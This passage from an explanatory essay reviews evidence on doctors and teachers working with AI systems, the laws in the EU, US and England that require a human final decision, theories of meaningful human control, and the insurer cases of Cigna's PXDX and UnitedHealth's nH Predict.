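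Only ten of the 74 papers included experiments that gave people feedback on the correct answers, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Compared with the better partner working alone, hybrids had an average effect of +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. They found a larger difference when people also saw explanations. The average was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer as well as a right one, and feedback lets them find out which has happened.

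Nobody has shown that the feedback caused the difference, because no experiment in the set gave it to some participants and withheld it from others. More than a third of the 98 results come from a single paper, in which people classified beer reviews and Amazon reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Even if this advice is right, hospitals may find it hard to follow. The same paper points out that late or unreliable feedback gets in the way of learning. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not find out for years whether it showed an early cancer, and an emergency doctor often hands the patient over before anyone knows the diagnosis. A teacher who marks essays may never receive a "correct" mark to compare with. Hospitals and exam boards could create feedback by mixing old cases with known answers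 into the normal workload, but this would take staff time.

### Doctors who use AI

Results in health care resemble the general ones. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes an analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. But fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which credits the analysis to Liu and colleagues, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner passed the case to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked only at language models and also found that doctors with a model did not always outperform the model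 alone.

The result that most weakened the belief in synergy came from a small trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher prompted it with carefully prepared instructions.

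So doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors without it, despite GPT-4's own high score. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, since the plausible range for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. It also didn't test why GPT-4 helped so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the usual explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions, remain hypotheses. GPT-4's 92% is uncertain too, because it comes from three runs on six cases. It is also a share of rubric points, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

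A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases and scoring but gave the collaboration a set structure. A customised version of GPT-4 compared its own assessment with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's opinion before answering, and they averaged 85%. The others averaged 75% when they answered alone and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. This is clear augmentation, and it suggests that the design of the collaboration explains part of the disappointing result in the earlier trial.

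This still isn't synergy, because the AI alone had the highest average, which Everett and colleagues give as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results, although the difference between it and the two groups could be due to chance. The trial also gives little support to the idea that doctors should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the group that answered first. The transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. That influence makes the AI's second opinion less likely to correct a doctor's mistakes.

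Results differ again when the question is how to manage a patient's care rather than what the diagnosis is. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases about treatment, further tests and similar choices. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, better than those without it (35.7%) and about as well as GPT-4 alone (43.7%). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The rubric gave credit for every reasonable point and deducted nothing for wrong ones, so Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have scored better because of their length.

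### AI alone against doctors

As models become more accurate, a doctor has to correct a larger share of their errors for the hybrid to do better than the model alone. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. On 70 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview named the right diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. If a doctor kept 95% of a model's correct answers, she would have to correct about 13% of GPT-4's errors for the hybrid to match the model's accuracy, but about 39% of o1-preview's.

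On the five management cases from the trial with 92 physicians, o1-preview had a median score of 86%, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because different people graded the new answers and the rubric still gave long answers higher scores. No doctor worked with o1-preview, so the result can't show whether a doctor would have made its answers better or worse.

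The most realistic part of the study used emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using what the record contained at the time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The figures below, from the version of the study with 79 patients, show how often the model and each physician listed the right diagnosis or a very close one.

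| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and three at admission. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, without the word "superhuman" in its title. The published version has 76 patients, and epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, gives its triage figures as 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Two physicians at one hospital are weak evidence for a claim about doctors in general, but the model did well on real, often messy records.

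These results leave plenty of room for a hybrid to do better. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in about a third of the patients. A doctor who kept 95% of its correct answers would be more accurate than o1 if she corrected more than about 10% of its errors. Her chances of doing so depend on how often doctors correctly diagnose the patients o1 misses, which the totals don't show. Brodeur and colleagues say that their study measured only the model's performance, and that researchers still need to study how doctors and models work together.

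The model's advantage is also less certain for the most dangerous errors. In a set of teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for presenting its reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, while experienced physicians did so on 28 of 80. But it did not list a significantly larger share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are conditions that would be dangerous to overlook, than the physicians did. If a hospital cares more about harm than accuracy, this second comparison should count for more, although it covers only 18 cases.

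MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg, comes closer to doing a doctor's whole job. In a simulated hospital, it questioned the patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment without a doctor's help. Across 311 simulated records, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly and physicians 78.1%, according to Hindustan Times's report on the study, which *Nature* published in June 2026. To match MIRA's accuracy, a doctor who kept 95% of its correct answers would have to correct about 36% of its errors. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the system as a "co-pilot", but a comparison between MIRA and physicians can't show how well MIRA would do when working with a physician.

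*Nature* published a study of Google's AMIE at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that AMIE did as well as 21 primary care physicians, and sometimes better, in 100 invented cases that ran over several visits. Both systems run on base models that were already outdated when the studies appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so newer versions would probably score higher.

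*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE as an aid. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented content, in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists usually caught these, and assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall than those made without it. But the trial did not directly test AMIE working alone, so it can't show whether the hybrid was more accurate than both of its parts.

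### What simulated cases leave out

GPT-4 scored 92% on summaries of real patients' cases. Clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written the summaries. An argument for AI alone, summarised by epocrates, describes these as "real patient cases", but Goh and colleagues warn that such cases don't test whether anyone can question a patient or collect the information. They also say their results don't justify using a language model for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

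The same problem affects MIRA, even though it asked its own questions. Its patient was another AI, whose answers matched the histories in the clinical notes, as Nature Asia explains. An artificial patient can't mention a symptom that the original doctor failed to write down, or become breathless halfway through a sentence. The emergency study used real records, but nurses and doctors had written them after seeing the patient, so "AI alone" still depended on their work. In all these tests, the physicians lost the advantage of seeing the patient.

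The tests may favor doctors in other ways. The physicians in the trials by Goh and colleagues had up to an hour for a handful of cases and no other patients to see. A tired doctor at the end of a night shift might have scored lower than 74%, while GPT-4's score would have stayed the same. It is therefore hard to say whether a real clinic would shift the comparison toward doctors or AI.

The scores also don't measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them measured short-term performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients or hospitals. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that an accurate diagnosis is only part of those decisions.

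Sometimes there isn't a single correct answer to score. Goh and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of the lung. Such a lump has a high chance of being cancer, and a good model will predict that, but the best next step depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, and an outpatient scan for someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure. For a patient who doesn't have long to live, repeating the scan from time to time and doing nothing else may be better.

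## What laws and professional rules say about the final decision

When the best treatment depends on the patient, as with the lump in the lung, someone has to choose it, and many laws and professional rules require a person to make that choice. But "a human decides" can refer to at least five different duties, which the table applies to the history teacher whose program suggested a mark of 62.

| Duty | What the teacher must do | Essays he must look at |
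|---|---|---|
| Make the decision | Judge the essay himself and set the mark | All |
| Confirm the decision | Approve or change the 62 before it counts | All, perhaps briefly |
| Be able to override it | Nothing, unless he wants to change the mark | None |
| Review it on request | Reconsider the mark if the pupil objects | Disputed ones |
| Supervise the system | Watch for faults, and stop using the program if it goes wrong | Perhaps a sample |

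Only the first two duties meet the rule that a person makes the final decision. Under the other three, a mark can count even if no teacher has read the essay.

### A duty to make the decision

California has one of the strictest rules. American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and some use software to help review requests for coverage. SB 1120, a state law in effect since January 2025, forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

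The law requires a professional to make the decision. A reviewer who approves a list of 50 suggested denials without opening the files hasn't considered what the law requires them to consider. The law is less clear about approvals. It bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care, which seems to leave an insurer free to approve requests automatically, but the next sentence reserves every decision about medical necessity for a professional. The law also applies only to insurers' reviews, so it doesn't govern how a Californian radiologist uses the program that marks her mammograms.

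Professional bodies do address the treating doctor, though their positions are not law. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them. This comes close to requiring clinicians to make the decision. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which puts the doctor first. Its November 2023 principles call for specified points at which a person intervenes in decisions influenced by AI, and for doctors to apply their judgment earlier when the possible harm is greater. A hospital could meet the first request by having a doctor confirm the AI's recommendation, at least where the possible harm is small.

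### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made without human involvement. It applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The article prohibits such decisions unless the person consents or another exception applies, such as the decision being necessary for a contract (National Law Review). An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

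Article 22 therefore contains two of the five duties. Normally a person must at least confirm the decision, and under those two exceptions a person must review it on request. In addition, a hospital may use health data in fully automated decisions only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" is difficult to apply. If an employee clicks "accept" on every score, the process is no longer literally fully automatic, but the employee has changed nothing. The EU's highest court faced a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. Lenders use the scores when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice.

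The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The judges relied on the account of the German court in Wiesbaden, which said that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. They sent the case back to that court to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

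Without this ruling, both SCHUFA and the lender could have avoided Article 22. SCHUFA would have said that it didn't lend money, and the lender could have pointed to the employee who handled the application. Under the ruling, what the lender does matters more than who it says makes the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to schools and hospitals. Suppose a company scores university applicants from 0 to 100, and admissions officers reject 98% of those who score below 40. A rejected applicant could argue that the score was the decision, even if an admissions officer signed the letter. But the ruling concerned credit contracts and a score from a separate company, so it is less certain how a court would rule on a hospital that runs its own software, or a doctor who treats a patient after reading a risk score.

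This test can't show whether people thought about a score before following it, because the record is the same either way. The court also didn't set a percentage above which following a score counts as "drawing strongly" on it, so an organisation can't tell from its override rate alone whether it is legally safe.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the national governments appeared to drop that change. The GDPR proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026, although both are called the "Digital Omnibus".

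### Which systems are high-risk in EU law

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its rules on human oversight apply only to systems in the legal category "high-risk". The two routes into this category that matter for centaurs are Annex III, which is a list of uses, and the law on products such as medical devices.

For education, Annex III contains four uses, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the law as amended in July 2026:

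- deciding who is admitted to a school, college or course, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what students have learned;
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can enter;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

A system can be on this list even if a teacher makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples, including programs that propose grades for tests and quizzes that count towards a final evaluation, and programs that recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to educators. So the program that suggested 62 would be high-risk if the essay counted towards the pupil's final grade, even though the teacher entered 68.

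A listed system can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. This exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, and checks for unusual patterns in past decisions. The Commission's examples include a program that averages a pupil's marks and one that flags a teacher who suddenly gives low grades for work that used to earn high ones. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which roughly means using data about them to assess or predict their personal characteristics.

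The order of work therefore has legal consequences. A program that proposes marks before the teacher decides is normally high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies after he has finished, like the second reader that picks out essays for him to reread, may be exempt. This distinction is sensible, within limits, because the teacher in the second case has formed his own view before the program can influence it.

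One of the Commission's examples is harder to accept. A human proctor watching an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The Commission treats this as exempt, on the grounds that the system improves the result of a completed human activity. But the proctor has only formed a suspicion and still has to decide whether to start an investigation. An AI report that the student's typing is "consistent with cheating" could easily affect that decision.

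The list of high-risk uses also leaves out some decisions that can hurt students. It doesn't include programs that check homework for plagiarism, because the fourth use covers only tests. A false accusation from one of these programs may harm a pupil as much as one from an exam-monitoring system, but only the exam-monitoring system is classed as high-risk. The Commission also excludes learning companions that adjust the material and pace for pupils with dyslexia or autism, reasoning that they don't determine grades. The wording of the second use seems broader than that, since it expressly includes evaluating outcomes to steer someone's learning.

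Most medical AI becomes high-risk through device law. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that device before it goes on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves. The radiologist's mammogram program is almost certainly high-risk, whether she confirms every result or the hospital lets it clear scans alone.

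Device makers tried to change this in 2026. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wanted AI requirements for medical technology to come only through the existing device laws. The July amendment made a similar arrangement for machinery but not for medical devices. A second Commission proposal, from December 2025, would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If it passes, the oversight duties described below could apply to hospitals in a different form.

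Annex III also lists a few health-related AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services and those used to triage emergency patients.

### What makers and users must do

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the "provider", usually the company that develops a system, and the "deployer", such as the hospital or school that uses it. Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider builds and supplies the system. In the text that the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

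- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate" to the case, so a grading program doesn't need the same controls as software that adjusts a patient's drug dose.

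The second item addresses automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it missed, because one relies on it. Article 14 uses the term and mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. It requires the provider to enable users to be aware of the bias, but it does not require the radiologist to be free of it or the hospital to measure how often she accepts a wrong result.

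The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a hospital or school. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendment did not change that wording, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it seems to present a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. A school would therefore have to tell a pupil that a program had helped to mark her exam, even if a teacher made the final decision.

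Together, the two articles require that a person supervise the system and be able to override it, but they impose no general duty to make or confirm each decision. If a school lets a program set marks, and a trained teacher can see the marks, change any of them and switch the program off, the school can reasonably argue that it satisfies Article 14 even if the teacher changes none.

The one exception in Article 14 supports this reading. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. The legislators explicitly required confirmation of every case for these identifications, but not for cancer diagnoses or exam marks. Other laws may still require human confirmation in those cases. If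 a mark significantly affects a pupil's future, Article 22 of the GDPR can prohibit a fully automated decision that Article 14 of the AI Act would allow.

The two articles leave hospitals and schools a good deal of discretion. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and "support" could mean more time per scan or just a telephone number for technical help. It is unclear whether these duties give anyone real control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight remains hard to define, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of automation bias.

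### When the EU duties begin

As of October 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to any hospital or school. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
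|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including all four in education and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules apply to education from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Many systems will have longer. If a company puts a grading program on the market before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the rules generally don't apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect many state schools and public hospitals. A private school using an older, unchanged program might never have to follow Article 26 for it.

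The amendment also weakened the duty, in force since February 2025, of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. According to the amendment's introduction, they must now take measures to support such knowledge instead of guaranteeing a level of it. Cooley, a law firm, describes the new version as reducing the burden of proof on individual organisations. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training, but until it applies, only the weaker duty covers a teacher who checks a program's marks.

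### The American line between advice and device

American device law also considers what a doctor can do with a program's output, but for a different purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 some decision support software is not a device at all. Such software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
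2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The mammogram program fails the first condition, so it is a device even if the radiologist checks its results carefully. A program that recommends a blood pressure drug could meet all four conditions if it shows the doctor the guideline and the readings it used, but it would fail the fourth if it gave only the name of the drug. The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't be expected to review the reasoning first. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to programs that offer a single recommendation, provided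 that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

In drawing this line, the law treats a doctor's ability to check and override the software's advice as a reason to leave the software unregulated, but it imposes none of the five duties on her. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a program can remain unregulated even if most of its users never open the explanation. Counting as a device doesn't mean a program needs a human decision-maker either, since the FDA has authorised some devices to act without one.

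EU and American rules can therefore treat the same program in opposite ways. In the EU, a program that recommends treatment to a doctor is normally a high-risk medical device, and its provider must build in a way for the doctor to override it. In the United States, the doctor's power to override the program can help exempt it from device regulation.

### Rules for schools and colleges

Exam boards in England have a clearer rule. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications there, said in 2024 that an exam board may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. The rule is compatible with using a program to check a human examiner's marks, as in the design where the two mark separately. It is less clear how much the examiner would have to do if the program marked first. An examiner who approved 200 suggested marks an hour would hardly be marking, so the rule protects students better if Ofqual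 interprets marking as a duty to decide the mark.

Guidance for schools is broader and usually has no legal force. In 2023 the US Department of Education recommended keeping "humans in the loop" when schools use AI. It compared good educational technology to an electric bicycle, which adds power while the rider steers, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum cleaner, which works unattended. In this view, teachers should decide what the patterns in pupils' data mean and what to do about them. In a July 2025 letter on using federal money for AI, the department said educators should lead such use. Neither the 2023 guidance nor the letter specifies which decisions a teacher must make and which she may only confirm.

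In its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI systems but says a system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It also calls for a human-centred approach in its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education. Responsibility doesn't exactly match any of the five duties. A head teacher can accept responsibility for every mark in the school without having read any of the essays. This gives a wronged pupil someone to complain to but doesn't make the marks more accurate.

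A 2025 Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, requires community colleges (which offer courses of up to about two years after high school) to use qualified human instructors. The colleges may not make an AI program the sole source of instruction in a course, but instructors may use AI to support their teaching. This requirement for a person's presence in the course is closest to a duty to supervise. But it governs instruction rather than individual decisions, so a college could apparently comply by having a qualified instructor give the lectures while an AI program marked every assignment.

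## What makes human control meaningful

A law can require someone to make, confirm or supervise a decision without giving that person a real chance to change it. Control is meaningful only if the person has the power, knowledge, time and freedom to change the outcome, and a signature isn't evidence that they had any of these.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that they hoped would also suit civilian uses such as transport and healthcare.

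### Reasons and responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who can't go outside to help someone doesn't meet the first requirement, because he sees why he should go but his phobia stops him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process and arrive at two conditions.

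The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts behind them. It concerns how the system would behave if the situation were different. In one example, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It does well on the photographs it was given, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A mammogram program that had learned to recognise the scanners used at cancer clinics would fail in the same way, since removing the tumour from the image wouldn't lower the cancer score it gives.

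Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The radiologist cleared the unchanged patch, and the history teacher raised the suggested 62 to a 68. The results followed their reasons because both were able to act on those reasons. To meet the tracing condition as well, both need to know roughly where their programs go wrong and accept that a patient or pupil could fairly blame them.

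A system can easily end up with nobody who meets the tracing condition. For example, the engineers behind the mammogram program might know that it misses cancers in dense tissue, but assume that any missed cancer is the radiologist's responsibility. She might accept that responsibility but think the program is better than it is. No one person then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

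But neither condition requires a person to look at each case. The relevant reasons can be a designer's or a lawmaker's, and people can exercise control well before the result. A hospital that lets software clear low-risk scans could meet both conditions if its chief radiologist has tested the software, knows its limits and answers for its mistakes. Control can also serve bad ends. In their account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is in control of an unlawful attack. So the theory explains what it takes for people to control a machine but doesn't establish that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis.

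### Four conditions for the person who checks

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) addresses a question closer to the final-decision rule. It gives four conditions under which the person overseeing a system can actually reduce its risks. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose any available action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

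Here is how each condition could fail for the radiologist and the teacher.

| Condition | The radiologist lacks it if | The teacher lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The hospital acts on the score before she has read the scan | The school's software resets his 68 to 62 |
| Epistemic access | She can't see the earlier scan | He sees the suggested mark but not the essay |
| Self-control | She is too exhausted to concentrate | He has 200 essays to finish by morning |
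| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on agreeing with the program | He wants to punish a pupil he dislikes |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no difference, like a stop button that doesn't work. A box for the teacher's mark would be a pseudo-option if the software ignored what he typed.

They also argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so on their definition a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A teacher who marks down a pupil out of spite is fully responsible for the mark, but he isn't protecting anyone from the program's mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper based on design workshops, adds that making the work satisfying could encourage the right intentions, though it can't stop someone with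 bad ones.

This definition suits the final-decision rule better because it concerns a particular person at the moment of decision. Its weak point is that epistemic access is hard to verify. A radiologist might have the full record, an hour to spare and a clear explanation of the program's score, and still be unable to see a cancer that the program missed. By the definition she lacks epistemic access, because she doesn't know there is a risk. The hospital couldn't discover this by checking what it had given her, so it would have to test whether she finds the program's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees but leave open how much each setting needs.

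### Oversight as a licence to use bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Government algorithms have caused serious injustices, but many policies allow them as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision, on the assumption that this person will prevent further injustices. If people can't oversee the algorithms as intended, the policy reassures the public and reduces scrutiny without fixing the problem.

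The American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor could review is a medical example of what worries him.

One reply is that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators succeeded, and others suggesting that practice with faulty outputs helps people spot faults later, though they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Another reply is that a hospital or agency without an oversight rule might use the same flawed tool with nobody checking it.

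Neither reply defeats Green's argument, because he objects only to treating a human check as a safeguard when nobody has shown that it works. Sterz and colleagues report that this criticism has led to calls for institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. That seems right to me only as a demand for evidence, and it allows human checks that are shown to work.

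### Blame without control

A human check can also harm the person who performs it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Like Doctorow, she compares the worker to a car's crumple zone. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises her idea, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

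The radiologist whose hospital doubled her workload could end up in this position. If a patient sues over a missed tumour, the hospital can point to her signature, discipline her, and keep both the program and the workload.

Some blame may still be fair, as when a radiologist had plenty of time and didn't look at the scan. Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver who was in no state to avoid a crash is still responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight that their systems will let them do their duty. By the same reasoning, a doctor who accepts an impossible quota without protest bears some responsibility for the results, but so do the manager who set the quota and any designers who made the program hard to check. Elish's warning still holds, because it is about blame that stops at the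 nearest person.

People seem to notice when they have no real control. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The finding is about how overseers saw themselves, so it can't show whom a court or a newspaper would blame. But it suggests a further problem for the tracing condition, which requires someone who accepts responsibility. A doctor who thinks her signature changes nothing may stop feeling responsible for what she signs.

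### Denials signed in about a second

American health insurance is a practical test of these definitions. Many states expect an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

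Cigna's PXDX system listed the illnesses for which the insurer would cover each test or procedure. A computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. PXDX was simple matching software, so a doctor's signature can lose its meaning even without advanced AI.

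One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal.

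By the four conditions, the doctors who signed had almost no control. Perhaps they could have refused to sign a denial, but without the file they could not know which one to refuse. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, which gave them little reason to slow down. Actually reviewing the 300,000 claims, at five minutes a file, would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for two months.

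The theory of tracking and tracing, however, implies that PXDX may have been under meaningful human control. The system did what Cigna's executives wanted, some of them understood it well, and a former official said the legal department had approved it. But the control belonged to the executives, and when an insurer promises that a doctor will review a claim, the doctor who signs is the one who needs it.

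Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings. It disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That was true for van Terheyden, who had already had his test, but he still received the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California, claiming that it broke a state requirement for thorough, fair and objective reviews, according to The Hospitalist. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the case as *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna was still fighting it in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

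### Staff held to an algorithm's estimate

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is mainly about whether clinical staff are free to depart from its estimates. The program compares a patient with a database of past patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT investigated it in 2023 and, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

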